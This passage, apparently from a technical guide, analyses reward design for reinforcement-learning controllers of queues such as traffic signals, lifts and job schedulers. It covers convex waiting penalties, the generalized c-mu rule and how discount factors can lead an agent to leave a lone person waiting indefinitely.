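which is why the cost of a short wait is roughly quadratic. The formula gives 0.55 for 10 steps and 18.3 for 60. Discounting the later charges lowers these to the 0.5 and 12.5 in the table. The factor 1 − γ also explains why the cost vanishes as γ nears 1: at γ = 0.999, a 10-step wait costs 0.05 and a 60-step wait 1.8.

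The discounted difference reward favors the side-road driver more than the undiscounted sum suggested. The agent gains by letting the driver go after about 35 steps, whereas under a flat running charge it never does better by serving that driver. Serving the driver raises the main road's accumulated waiting by 36 steps, from 55 to 91, but the driver's own wait keeps growing until the driver is served. The 35-step figure hardly changes with γ as long as γ is below 1. The agent can time this reliably only if it can tell how long the driver has waited, which SUMO-RL's default observation doesn't include.

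Real rewards often include other terms, such as a penalty for changing the lights, that don't shrink with the waiting cost. The shrinking can therefore change the best policy, although multiplying the entire reward by a positive constant would not. With SUMO-RL's usual five seconds between decisions and γ = 0.99, a driver who waits a minute adds a net cost of only 3.6 seconds, which a small penalty on light changes could outweigh. The agent also has to learn this small net cost from 60 seconds of charges and a later 60-second refund that nearly cancel.

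### How the difference reward performs

Alegre and colleagues simulated a grid of 16 junctions controlled by agents with this reward and γ = 0.99. After training, the vehicles' total accumulated wait was around 500 seconds, compared with around 2,200 under fixed-time lights. However, the agents had to change the lights after 50 seconds of green, so no road could stay red indefinitely. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the reward alone would have prevented indefinite waits.

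Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested each of three measures as a penalty on the measure itself and as a reward for its fall since the last action. They used γ = 0.8. The table gives the average waits in seconds.

| Measure | Demand | Penalty on the measure | Reward for its fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue length | Medium | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Queue length | High | 16.2 | 18.9 |
| Stopped time | Medium | 11.9 | 16.6 |
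| Stopped time | High | 26.3 | 29.2 |
| Time lost | Medium | 9.2 | 13.5 |
| Time lost | High | 15.8 | 22.5 |

The rewards based on a fall in delay were among the worst performers, although seven earlier studies had used them. This is weaker evidence against SUMO-RL's default than it looks, partly because the time-lost version compares delay in the latest interval with delay in the one before, rather than accumulated totals. The shaping argument also implies that, with γ below 1, rewarding a fall in queue length or time lost should lead to the same best policy as penalizing the measure directly, so most of the gap in those rows probably comes from how well the agents learned. Their inputs covered only the last 12 seconds, while a reward for change also depends on what happened before the latest action. In the queue rows, the gap at high demand is smaller than the spread between test runs.

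Rewards with similar names can be calculated differently. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) defines "change of delay" over the vehicles currently in the system. Under that heading it lists *Traffic Light Control Using Deep Policy-Gradient and Value-Function Based Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which instead adds up the delay of every vehicle that has appeared since the start. A vehicle's delay then stays in the total after it leaves, so its departure doesn't cancel the earlier penalty.

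*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Light Control in Vehicular Networks* (2018) also keeps departed vehicles in its total, and notes that its reward is therefore never positive. This is in effect a running charge for waiting. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control by a Nash Deep Q-network Approach* (2023) defines its total only as the waiting time of "all vehicles" in a period, so it is unclear whether departed vehicles count. A designer who inherits such code can check whether the reward ever goes above zero. If it does, the code is probably refunding a vehicle's waiting cost when the vehicle departs.

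### Rewards paid only at the end

Some measures can't be computed until a run is over. *RLScheduler* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) trains a scheduler for computing clusters on sequences of 256 jobs. The agent receives a reward of 0 after every decision except the last, when it receives the score for the whole sequence, such as the negative of the average slowdown.

This avoids the main fault of a charge at service. The sequence ends only when the agent has scheduled every job, so the score covers every job. Discounting wouldn't reward delay either, because the score arrives after the same number of decisions whichever order the agent picks.

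The protection depends on the list being finite. On a working cluster new jobs keep arriving, and a scheduler that always puts a certain kind of job last may never run it. Zhang and colleagues tested their agent on longer sequences of 1,024 jobs, which were also finite.

A single score for 256 decisions is also hard to learn from. In one set of job records, the average slowdown of a sequence was usually close to 1 but sometimes reached 80,000, and training on those records had not stabilized after 100 rounds. Zhang and colleagues solved this by training first without the easiest sequences and the most extreme ones, then on all the sequences. The first stage leaves out the sequences with the longest waits, so a designer who copies the method should keep the second stage.

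*Deep Back-Filling* (2024), another cluster scheduler, gives rewards at intermediate intervals. Its agent makes a batch of decisions and receives a negative reward before the clock advances to the next job arrival or completion. According to the paper, a delayed reward lets the agent take in the whole problem, but the agent can fail to learn if the delay is too long. The reward includes the jobs' waiting time, so waiting jobs add to the penalty long before the run ends.

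### Which charge to choose

For most systems, the designer should apply a running charge to everyone who is still waiting, so that each further step of waiting lowers the reward, whether or not the agent ever serves the person. In the OpenEnv version of SUMO-RL, changing the reward setting from "diff-waiting-time" to "queue" does this. A flat charge still leaves the side-road driver at the red light, so the designer also has to decide how the charge should grow.

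The discounted difference reward already includes a growing charge of (1 − γ)w per step for each person. A designer who wants a growing charge should write it into the reward directly and choose its size, so that a later change to γ doesn't also change the charge.

The difference can still speed up learning if the designer adds it to a running charge as W(t) − γW(t+1), keeping the γ. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the guarantee covers potentials (the function Φ) that stay fixed over time, so the designer shouldn't change the definition of W during training.

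A reward at the end is reasonable when the job list is finite, the agent must serve everyone on it, and the measure can't be split into steps. Charging for waiting at the time of service is acceptable only when something outside the agent's control guarantees prompt service. Sometimes no other charge is possible, for example because the system learns how long someone waited only when they reach the front. The designer should then at least add a charge at the end of each run for everyone still waiting, and keep runs short enough for that charge to affect the agent's decisions.

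## Choose how fast the penalty grows with the wait

If the penalty is 1 per step, the 5,000th step of a wait adds as much as the first. The designer can instead make the penalty per step rise as a person's wait grows. How fast it rises determines how much extra waiting the agent will impose on others to end one long wait, and so how long the side-road driver stays at the red light.

### Ten short waits or one long one

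Ten people who wait 6 minutes each wait 60 minutes in total, the same as one person who waits an hour. A *linear* penalty, which adds the same amount for every step waited, is the same in both cases. If the penalty is the square of each wait, the total is 10 × 6² = 360 for the ten short waits and 60² = 3,600 for the long one.

The same thing happens when the agent has to choose between two people. Suppose one has waited a steps and the other b steps, with a larger than b. The agent can serve one of them now and the other k steps later. If the person who has waited longer goes first, the final waits are a and b + k. If that person goes second, the waits are a + k and b. Both pairs add up to a + b + k, so a linear penalty gives the agent no reason to prefer either. With squares, making the longer-waiting person go second costs more:

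[(a + k)² + b²] − [a² + (b + k)²] = 2k(a − b).

The extra penalty grows with the gap between the two waits. Any convex penalty favours the same choice, because k more steps add more penalty to a long wait than to a short one. For the three drivers from earlier, the waits add up to 11 in both orders, but their squares add up to 9 + 9 + 25 = 43 in order of arrival and 49 + 9 + 1 = 59 with the latest arrival first.

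To apply a squared penalty as a running charge, the designer charges the difference between one square and the next:

(w + 1)² − w² = 2w + 1.

The first step of a wait adds a penalty of 1, the second adds 3, the third adds 5, and so on. After three steps the penalties add up to 9, which is 3². If the agent never serves someone, each step that person waits adds a larger penalty than the one before.

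The designer has to square each person's wait before adding the waits together. If the total is squared instead, ten waits of 6 minutes and one of 60 both give 60² = 3,600, and the agent is again indifferent between them. Squaring the number of people present at each step is worse for the side-road driver. The penalty per step is then 11² = 121 for leaving the driver there and 13² = 169 for serving, so the gap in favour of never serving grows from 2 to 48.

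### When order changes the spread but not the average

John Kingman proved a general form of this result in 1962. The order of service does not change the average wait, and serving people in order of arrival gives the lowest variance, a measure of how widely the waits spread around their average. Kapadia lists the conditions in *The general N server finite queue*. Arrivals must be independent of service times, no server may be idle while someone is waiting, and the queue must empty from time to time. Kingman assumed nothing else about how arrivals or service times vary.

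This is because the order determines who gets each service slot, but not when the slots come up. The total wait is the sum of the slot times minus the sum of the arrival times, and neither sum depends on the order. So swapping any two people who are out of arrival order lowers the sum of squared waits, as in the two-person example. This works only if the agent doesn't choose people by how long they will take to serve, because serving the quick ones first would make later slots come up sooner.

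The order of service can greatly change how much waiting times vary. *A Bound on the Variance of the Waiting Time in a Queueing System* (2011) proves that, under Kingman's conditions, serving the latest arrival first gives the highest variance of any order. For example, in a textbook queue with one server, random arrivals and random service times that average one minute, people wait 9 minutes on average if the server is busy 90% of the time. That average is the same whether the server takes the earliest or the latest arrival first, but the standard deviation rises from about 10 minutes with the earliest first to about 41 with the latest first.

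The average squared wait equals the variance plus the square of the average. If the average can't change, the only way to lower the average squared wait is to make waits more even. *Decision-Theoretic Group Elevator Scheduling* (Nikovski and Brand, 2003) describes the average squared wait as a criterion that expresses a preference for small variance.

The junction doesn't meet two of Kingman's conditions, because the main-road queue never empties and nobody moves while the lights change. Letting the side-road driver through therefore raises the total wait, and the penalty has to grow enough to outweigh that increase.

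### How long the side-road driver waits

Under the flat charge, the agent did best by never serving the side-road driver. If the penalty is instead the square of each driver's wait, the main road adds 10² = 100 per step, because one driver leaves at every step after waiting 10 steps. After the agent serves the side road, each main-road driver waits 13 steps, and the penalty rises to 13² = 169 per step. Serving the side-road driver therefore adds 69 to the penalty at every later step. If that driver has already waited w steps, leaving them there for one more step adds 2w + 1, which reaches 69 at w = 34. Until then, each step of delay lowers the total penalty.

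The changeover makes little difference. The agent starts changing the lights one step earlier, and the driver still leaves after 34 steps. The table gives the total cost over 100 steps, including the changeover.

| Plan | Flat charge | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Never serve the driver | 1,100 | 20,000 |
| Serve at once | 1,298 | 16,828 |
| Serve after a wait of 34 steps | 1,232 | 15,706 |

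The agent can follow the last plan only if it can tell how long the driver has waited. Discounting can also change the best moment to serve.

A squared penalty doesn't set a maximum wait. If the main-road queue has n drivers and again runs exactly at capacity, serving the side road adds (n + 3)² − n² = 6n + 9 per step, so the side-road driver waits 3n + 4 steps. With 30 drivers on the main road, that is 94 steps. The side-road driver always waits a little over three times as long as the drivers on the main road.

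Programmers often cap rewards to keep training stable, but a cap can undo the effect of a growing penalty. If the code limits each person's charge to 50 per step, the side-road driver's charge never reaches 69, and the agent again does best by leaving the driver there forever. Dividing every reward by the same constant would be safer, because it leaves their proportions unchanged.

### Higher powers, the longest wait and thresholds

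A designer can raise waits to a power other than 2. The second column below shows how many 6-minute waits add up to the same penalty as one 60-minute wait. The third shows how long the side-road driver waits at the junction.

| Power | 6-minute waits equal to one of 60 minutes | Side-road driver's wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | No end |
| 1.5 | 32 | 103 steps |
| 2 | 100 | 34 steps |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 steps |
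| 4 | 10,000 | 17 steps |
| 10 | 10 billion | 13 steps |

At this junction, any power above 1 eventually gets the driver served. Raising the power from 1.5 to 2 shortens the wait by 69 steps, but raising it from 4 to 10 shortens it by only 4 steps. High powers also make training harder, because one unusually long wait can produce a penalty far larger than all the others.

As the power rises, the penalty comes closer to depending only on the longest wait. Van Mieghem (2003), in *Due-Date Scheduling*, uses this to handle deadlines. He divides each wait by the time allowed for that type of job and raises the result to a power. As the power grows, the best policy approaches serving the type whose oldest job has used up the largest share of its allowed time. An urgent patient who has waited 8 minutes out of 10 would go before a routine patient who has waited 45 out of 60.

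If the reward penalizes only the longest wait, the agent learns nothing from shorter ones. For example, if one person has already waited 500 steps, everyone else can wait up to 499 steps without changing the maximum. The best reward in the busier Ingolstadt tests partly avoided this by multiplying the longest wait by the length of the queue.

Another common choice is a threshold, such as a single penalty of 100 when a wait passes 60 steps. At the junction, main-road drivers wait only 13 steps even after the agent serves the side road, so the agent can serve the side-road driver before step 60 and avoid the penalty. But once the wait passes 60 steps, the agent has already incurred the penalty and has no further reason to serve that driver. If one person has waited 59 steps and another 61, the agent can avoid a penalty only by serving the first. If someone else is always about to pass 60, the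 person at 61 may wait indefinitely.

Repeating the charge at every step past the threshold gives the agent a continuing reason to act. The monthly fine on English hospitals works this way. But the monthly fine is the same for a patient who has waited 19 weeks as for one who has waited 90, so each patient's total charge grows linearly past the limit. To protect the patient at 90 weeks, the charge per step has to keep growing with the wait.

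Operators often set threshold targets, such as serving 95% of callers within a set time limit. Van Mieghem considers such targets more relevant in practice than average waiting costs. He notes that his method doesn't directly cover minimizing a weighted sum of the chances of missing each deadline, because that penalty isn't convex. A designer can report the share of people who wait too long, but should train the agent on a penalty that keeps rising after the limit.

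### A rule for whom to serve next

For some queues, theory gives a simple rule for acting on a convex penalty, which extends an older rule for linear penalties called the *cμ rule*. Under the cμ rule, the server always takes the type of job with the highest product c × μ, where c is the penalty for one minute of a person's waiting and μ is the service rate, or 1 divided by the average service time.

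Suppose a call centre with one agent handles simple calls that take 2 minutes and complex calls that take 10. Each caller's wait adds a penalty of 1 per minute. The penalty rate times the service rate is 0.5 for simple calls and 0.1 for complex ones, so the best policy under this linear penalty always takes simple calls first. If enough of them keep arriving, a complex call can wait indefinitely. Better training wouldn't help the complex caller, because the policy is already optimal for that penalty.

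Van Mieghem (1995), in *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs*, replaces the fixed cost c with the cost of one more minute for the person who has waited longest in each class. With C(w) as the total penalty for a wait of w and C′(w) as its rate of increase, the *generalized cμ rule* serves the class with the highest

μ × C′(w).

For squared waits, C′(w) = 2w, so the priority is twice the wait divided by the service time. A simple caller who has waited 3 minutes scores 2 × 3 / 2 = 3. A complex caller who has waited 20 minutes scores 2 × 20 / 10 = 4 and goes first. A complex call takes priority once it has waited five times as long as the oldest simple call.

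Van Mieghem points out that the rule is greedy. In a short interval, the chance of finishing a job is proportional to μ, and finishing it stops a cost that is growing at C′(w). The rule picks the class with the highest product of μ and C′(w), without planning further ahead. It doesn't require the arrival rates.

Van Mieghem proves that, within a class, serving in order of arrival is best on average for any convex penalty, provided service times in the class are alike and the server can't tell in advance who will be quick. The proof swaps two jobs that are out of order, much like the two-person example above. If the penalty is strictly convex, meaning it has no straight stretches, no other order is as good.

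Across classes, Van Mieghem makes a weaker claim, that the rule approaches the lowest possible cost as the system gets close to full capacity over a long period. In *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System*, Lee, Namkoong and Zeng (2024) found that a key step in his argument was stated without proof. They proved it for the version of the rule that uses the ages of waiting jobs. Their proof needs a slightly stronger form of convexity, which squared waits satisfy.

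At ordinary loads, the rule can act too late. Li, Gurushankar and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Upon the generalized cμ rule*, give the example of jobs that cost nothing until a deadline and a lot afterwards. They compete with jobs that have a constant cost. Before the deadline C′ is zero, so the rule gives the deadline jobs priority only once they are late. Li and colleagues instead use the expected cost a little later:

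μ × E[C′(w + X)].

Here E means the average over X, a random look-ahead time with an average of 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the rate at which that class arrives. If the server can handle one such job a minute and one arrives every two minutes, the look-ahead averages 2 minutes. If 0.9 arrive per minute, it averages 10 minutes. With squared waits, the rule adds this average to each job's wait, so it treats jobs in a busier class as if they had waited longer. In their simulations, the new rule did better than every existing rule they tested. *Dynamic scheduling with convex delay costs revisited*, which studies queues with several servers, also notes that the generalized rule leaves room for improvement in normal traffic.

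A designer can use such a rule as a benchmark for a trained agent, or in place of one. Lee and colleagues trained deep reinforcement learning agents with 672 different settings on a simulated queue with ten classes of job. Their version of the index rule, which allows for errors in classifying jobs, had a significantly lower cost than the best agent. The agents received the same reward function throughout, so designing the reward well doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn a good policy.

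When several servers work at different speeds on different jobs, the linear rule can let queues grow without limit, even if the servers have enough capacity for all the jobs. Krishnasamy, Arapostathis and colleagues (2018) showed this in *On Learning the cμ Rule in Single and Parallel Server Networks*.

### When some people take much longer to serve

Serving jobs in order of arrival can cause long waits when service times differ. *The Convoy Effect* (2026) simulates a single server with mostly quick jobs and a few very slow ones. Always taking the shortest job gave a much lower average time in the system than taking jobs in order of arrival. It also lowered the 95th and 99th percentiles, the times within which 95% and 99% of jobs finish. These results don't rule out starvation, because if fewer than 1 in 100 jobs are slow, all of them could fall beyond the 99th percentile.

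For example, suppose a 60-minute job arrives just before ten 1-minute jobs. In order of arrival, the short jobs wait between 60 and 69 minutes, and the average wait over all eleven jobs is about 59 minutes. If the short jobs go first, the long job waits 10 minutes and the average falls to 5. The total squared penalty is also lower, at 385 instead of 41,685. So a squared penalty doesn't force the agent to serve jobs in order of arrival when it knows how long each one will take.

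It may protect long jobs much less than a designer expects. Suppose a job that needs S hours has already waited a hours, and a job that needs s hours has just arrived. If the long job goes first, the squared waits add up to a² + S². If the short job goes first, they add up to (a + s)². The long job should go first only when

a > (S² − s²) / 2s.

For the 100-hour and 1-hour jobs from earlier, the limit is about 5,000 hours, or 208 days. If a new one-hour job is waiting each time the machine becomes free, an agent that compares only the two waiting jobs could pass over the long job for that long. With cubed waits, the limit falls to about 577 hours, or 24 days.

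If a designer strengthens the penalty for long jobs, average waits will probably rise, as they did in the supercomputer study described earlier. The designer has to decide how much of an increase is acceptable, since a convex penalty only encodes that decision.

### The lift controller of Crites and Barto

An early and well-known reinforcement learning system used squared waits. *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Crites and Barto, simulated four lifts in a ten-storey building during the afternoon rush, when most people are going down to the lobby. Each lift had its own agent, and all four received the same reward. At each floor, the agent mainly decided whether to stop or continue. Fixed rules handled the rest. For example, a lift could not pass a floor where a passenger wanted to get out.

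Crites and Barto considered several goals, including the average wait and the share of passengers who wait more than 60 seconds. They chose the sum of squared waits because it tends to keep waits low while "encouraging fair service".

They also gave the agents information about elapsed waits. The neural network that estimated the value of each action had 47 inputs. Eighteen described the nine "down" buttons. For each button, one input gave the time since someone had pressed it, and another indicated whether nobody had. A further input indicated whether the lift was at the floor with the longest-waiting passenger. The rest were the positions of the lifts, the lift's own direction, whether it was at the highest floor with someone waiting, and a constant.

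A lift button shows when the first person on a floor began waiting, but not how many others have joined since. The simulator had every passenger's arrival time, but a real building would not. Crites and Barto therefore tested a version of the penalty that used only the button times. They estimated the arrival rate on each floor from the time between the last two button presses, then calculated the expected penalty for the passengers who joined after the first.

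If passengers arrive at random at a rate of λ per second and someone pressed the button b seconds ago, the expected sum of squared waits on that floor is

b² + λb³/3.

The first term is the penalty for the passenger who pressed the button. The second is the expected total penalty for later arrivals, who are equally likely to have come at any moment since. After 30 seconds, with one arrival expected every ten seconds, the three expected later arrivals together add 900 to the penalty, the same as the first passenger. Training with these estimates worked slightly better than training with the true waits. Crites and Barto suggest this was because the algorithm was meant to learn averages anyway.

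They compared the trained agents with eight other controllers. The table shows five of those controllers and two versions of the trained system, one with a neural network shared by all the agents and one with a separate network for each. FIM and ESA are demanding methods that search through possible assignments of lifts. "Mixed traffic" adds four upward passengers a minute from the lobby, which the agents hadn't encountered in training.

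| Controller | Down only: average wait | Average squared wait | Over 60 s | Mixed traffic: average wait | Average squared wait | Over 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed zones | 21.4 s | 674 | 1.12% | 30.3 s | 1,643 | 13.50% |
| Longest wait first | 19.1 s | 534 | 0.89% | 23.5 s | 877 | 4.92% |
| Highest floor first | 16.8 s | 396 | 0.16% | 22.8 s | 884 | 5.10% |
| FIM | 16.0 s | 359 | 0.11% | 20.8 s | 685 | 3.10% |
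| ESA | 15.1 s | 338 | 0.25% | 20.1 s | 667 | 3.12% |
| Trained, shared network | 14.8 s | 320 | 0.09% | 18.6 s | 585 | 2.49% |
| Trained, separate networks | 14.7 s | 313 | 0.07% | 18.8 s | 593 | 2.40% |

The trained agents had the lowest average and squared waits in both conditions. A policy that always prioritized the longest-waiting passenger did much worse, and even left more people waiting over a minute. A lift that crosses the building for one person delays everyone else, so a good policy has to weigh the longest wait against the others.

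Nikovski and Brand later played down the result, noting that the agents beat the best alternative by only 2.65% in one scenario and needed 60,000 simulated hours of training, or nearly seven years. The 2.65% is for the average wait with downward traffic only. On squared waits, which the agents were trained to reduce, the gain over ESA was 7.4%, and about 12% in the mixed traffic. ESA was also given the length of each queue, which a real lift system wouldn't have. The simulated training took four days on a workstation of the time.

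A low average squared wait can also occur alongside a larger share of long waits. In a test with two upward passengers a minute, FIM and the shared-network agents had the same average squared wait of 476, but 1.53% of passengers waited over a minute with the shared-network agents, compared with 0.50% under FIM. Crites and Barto didn't report the longest wait. They also didn't train an agent on a linear penalty for comparison, so we can't tell how much squaring the wait contributed.

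There is also a catch in how they describe the cost. In their formula, the agent's total cost accumulates continuously, and they give the sum of squared waits as an example of the cost *at each instant*. Without discounting, a passenger who waits w seconds then adds

∫₀^w t² dt = w³/3.

If the penalty at each instant is w², where w is the wait so far, the total penalty grows with the cube of the wait rather than the square. The penalty for one 60-minute wait is then 100 times the combined penalty for ten 6-minute waits, instead of 10 times. At the junction, the side-road driver would wait 20 steps instead of 34. To make the total equal the square of the full wait, the penalty at each instant should be 2w. A designer who copies a formula from a paper should check whether it gives the penalty per step or the total for the whole wait.

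### Lift controllers since then

The lift problem in *Gym4ReaL*, a recent paper, uses a flat penalty instead of the squared one. The agent sees the lift's position and load, the number of people queuing on each floor and the number of new arrivals, but not how long anyone has waited. Two learning algorithms earned more total reward than rules that always sent the lift to the floor with the most or the fewest people waiting, but total reward doesn't show how long any one passenger waited.

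*Novel RL approach for efficient Elevator Group Control Systems* also uses a flat waiting penalty, in a simulation of six lifts and 15 floors at a university in Amsterdam. The agent's inputs include the floor of the new call, the time of day and the position, speed and load of each lift, but not how long earlier callers have been waiting. Both versions of the agent cut the average time per passenger by about 2 seconds, or 10%, compared with a modern rule-based controller.

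The control system provides some protection that the reward doesn't, because a lift works through its stops automatically once the agent assigns it to a call. The agent can't keep putting off that passenger in favour of newer ones. But one version of the agent, which decided yes or no separately for each lift, sometimes sent none, despite a penalty of 100 each time. Its average wait was still similar to that of the other version, which always sent at least one.

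## Choose the discount factor and the horizon

Even when the reward charges for every step of a person's wait, the agent can do best by never serving that person. Discounting makes this possible. If each step of waiting costs 1, a wait that never ends costs

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ),

which is 100 at γ = 0.99. If serving the person costs everyone else more than that, the agent earns a higher return by leaving them there. The length of the training runs can limit the cost of a wait in much the same way.

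### When an endless wait is cheaper

In the original side-road example, the main road never worked off the three extra drivers. Suppose instead that it has spare capacity. Changing the lights holds up 40 drivers for three steps, after which traffic flows as before. Serving the side-road driver then costs the others C = 40 × 3 = 120 person-steps, once. (Discounting within the three steps lowers this by about 1, which makes no difference here.)

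Serving the driver now costs C. Waiting one step and then serving costs 1 + γC. Waiting is cheaper when

1 + γC < C, that is, when C > 1 / (1 − γ).

The driver's elapsed wait doesn't appear in this comparison. If another step of waiting is cheaper now, it will be cheaper at the next step too, and at every step after that. Serving the driver after k more steps costs

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ) + γ^k C.

This is a weighted average of the cost of never serving and the cost of serving now, so one of those two options always has the lowest cost.

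| The agent serves the driver | Cost at γ = 0.99 | Cost at γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 120 | 120 |
| After 10 steps | 118 | 124 |
| After 100 steps | 107 | 152 |
| After 500 steps | 100.1 | 193 |
| Never | 100 | 200 |

At γ = 0.99 the agent never serves the driver, but at γ = 0.995 it serves the driver immediately. No discount factor would help in the original example, because three extra drivers waiting forever on the main road add a discounted penalty of nearly 3/(1 − γ), which is always more than the 1/(1 − γ) for leaving one driver waiting forever.

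The cap applies to each waiting person separately, so people who wait alone are most at risk of never being served. If a second driver joins the first and one green light lets both go, the waiting cost of leaving them there for ever is 200 at γ = 0.99, and the agent serves them.

Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove a similar result for robots. Even if every move has a positive cost, discounting can make it optimal for a robot to loop forever instead of going to a goal it could reach. In their example, a robot starts at position 0 on a line and its goal is at position 5. The five moves to the goal cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while pushing against the wall at position 0 costs 1 per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and pushing against the wall forever costs 10.

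The cap also depends on the length of a step. With five-second steps and γ = 0.99, the cap is 500 seconds of one person's waiting. If the designer switches to one-second steps and keeps γ at 0.99, the cap falls to 100 seconds, and restoring it takes γ = 0.998. Crites and Barto discounted by elapsed time because their lifts made decisions at irregular intervals, and this also avoided the problem. Some published discount factors give a very low cap. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues used γ = 0.8 for the junction in Greater Manchester, which gives a cap of 5 steps.

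### What a growing charge changes

If the penalty is the square of the wait, the next step adds 2w + 1 to the penalty of a driver who has already waited w steps. Waiting one more step is then better only while 2w + 1 < (1 − γ)C. The left side grows with w, so the deferral must eventually end.

The designer has to measure C with the same squared penalty. Suppose each of the 40 drivers would have waited 10 steps and now waits 13. Each adds 13² − 10² = 69, so C is 2,760 and (1 − γ)C is 27.6 at γ = 0.99. The agent serves the side-road driver after 14 steps, when 2w + 1 reaches 29 and first exceeds 27.6. At γ = 0.995, (1 − γ)C falls to 13.8 and the agent serves the driver after 7 steps. The discount factor still affects the length of the wait, but the wait now always ends.

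Limiting the charge per step can undo this, as it did without discounting.

The agent's state must also show when 14 steps have passed. The flat charge didn't require this, because the best choice was the same however long the driver had waited.

### Penalties at a deadline

A designer might instead give no penalty until a deadline and then a large one. Suppose the agent loses 100 if the side-road driver is still there after 600 steps. When the driver arrives, the discounted penalty is only 100 × 0.99^600 = 0.24.

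The agent may still serve the driver in time, because the discounted penalty grows as the deadline approaches, from 37 with 100 steps left to 90 with 10 steps left. If serving the driver means a loss of 40 for the others, the agent does best by acting just before the deadline.

If serving costs 120, however, the agent accepts the penalty, and after the deadline it has no reason left to serve the driver. A running charge of 1 per step would help, because the discounted charges for an endless wait would total 100 and the penalty would only have to make up the other 20.

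The agent also can't act just before step 600 if its observation at step 599 looks the same as at step 5.

Even when the agent meets the deadline, discounting can make it pass up an earlier chance to serve the driver with less delay to the main road. Suppose that a gap in traffic after 100 steps would let the driver through at a penalty of 5. Waiting until the deadline brings a penalty of 40, but 500 steps ahead that is discounted to 40 × 0.99^500 = 0.26. The agent therefore ignores the gap and later holds up the main road for eight times as long. At γ = 0.999, the later penalty would be discounted only to 24, and the agent would use the gap. Acting at the last moment also leaves no margin if something else delays the lights.

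### Moving the discount factor closer to 1

Under a flat charge, the agent serves the driver if γ is greater than 1 − 1/C. The threshold is about 0.992 for C = 120 and 0.999 for C = 1,000.

This is a simple case of what Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) call the *Blackwell discount factor*, above which every policy that is optimal with discounting also earns the highest possible average reward over an endless run. In *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, they prove that such a threshold exists for any problem with finitely many states and actions, and they give a formula for a value that is always high enough. *Thresholds for sensitive optimality and Blackwell optimality in stochastic games* (2025) tightens their bound.

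The formula requires the exact rewards and transition probabilities, which designers of learning agents seldom have. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) points out that the threshold depends on how long actions take to have consequences, which nobody knows in advance. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) reports that the threshold differed even between versions of the same test environment. At a junction, C changes with the traffic, so a discount factor that gets the driver served at noon could leave the driver unserved at rush hour.

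Setting γ very close to 1 would cover all these cases, but it makes learning harder. The agent learns a *value* for each situation, the return it expects from there. If 11 people are waiting on average, the value is roughly −11/(1 − γ), or −2,200 at γ = 0.995 and −11,000 at γ = 0.999. Delaying the side-road driver by one step changes the value by 1 − (1 − γ)C, which is 0.4 at γ = 0.995 and 0.88 at γ = 0.999. The agent has to detect that difference despite errors in its estimates of the much larger total.

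In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) propose subtracting the average reward from every reward. This removes the large constant and leaves the differences between situations. They tested the method on a task where an agent accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers. Without centering, typical learned values rose from 27 at γ = 0.9 to 1,434 at γ = 0.999, and the agent performed worse when γ was close to 1. With centering, the values stayed near 0.5 or below, and performance did not fall. However, the task has no long waits, because rejected jobs leave at once.

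The results were worse on harder tasks. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, trained four common algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered performance in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, although some of the drops were under 1%. In one version of a humanoid robot task, the algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their advantage over random actions. But on a swimming task, two of the algorithms did several times better with the higher γ. Centering made the losses much smaller but didn't eliminate them.

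None of these robot tasks involves a queue, so a designer can't use them to estimate how much a traffic controller would lose. But they suggest training at several discount factors rather than starting with the highest. Dewanto and Gallagher's experiments also suggest this. In a small navigation task, the threshold was about 0.83, and an agent with γ near that value learned the best policy faster than agents with higher values.

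Changing the shape of the discount curve wouldn't avoid the trade-off. Hyperbolic discounting multiplies a cost t steps ahead by 1/(1 + κt), where κ is a positive constant, so the total cost of waiting grows without limit as the wait gets longer. But Naik, Shariff and colleagues note that the total can then be infinite, which restricts the method to runs that end.

### Maximising the average reward

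Naik, Shariff and colleagues recommend dropping discounting for tasks that never end and maximising the average reward per step instead. Their main argument concerns agents that can't represent every possible policy because they use neural networks or other approximations. With discounting, one available policy may be better in some situations and another in others, so none is clearly best. The average reward gives each policy a single number, so they are easy to rank.

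Measuring the average cost per step over an endless run removes the cap for the side-road driver. Never serving the driver adds 1 to that average, while serving adds a one-time cost of C, which doesn't change the average, however large C is.

But a finite wait doesn't change the average either. An agent that serves the driver after a million steps gets the same average as one that serves the driver at once. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that reward collected in a finite time doesn't affect the average, and Dewanto and Gallagher call the criterion underselective for this reason.

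This can also leave a learning algorithm with little signal to learn from. Suppose the agent serves the driver with a probability of 0.001 at each step. The driver waits about 1,000 steps on average, yet the long-run average reward is the same as for immediate service. The average reward changes only when the probability reaches exactly zero. Grand-Clément and Petrik warn that such jumps can make learning by small policy adjustments inefficient.

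Some average-reward algorithms do better because they also learn *relative values*, which measure how much more or less reward than average the agent can expect from each situation. Accurate relative values show that another step of waiting adds 1 and gains nothing, so the agent serves the driver now.

The average does count recurring waits. If a new driver reaches the side road every 200 steps and each waits 50 steps, they add 0.25 to the average cost per step. *Performance of NPG in Countable State-Space Average-Cost RL* (Murthy, Maguluri and colleagues, 2024) uses Little's law to justify the total queue length as the cost per step.

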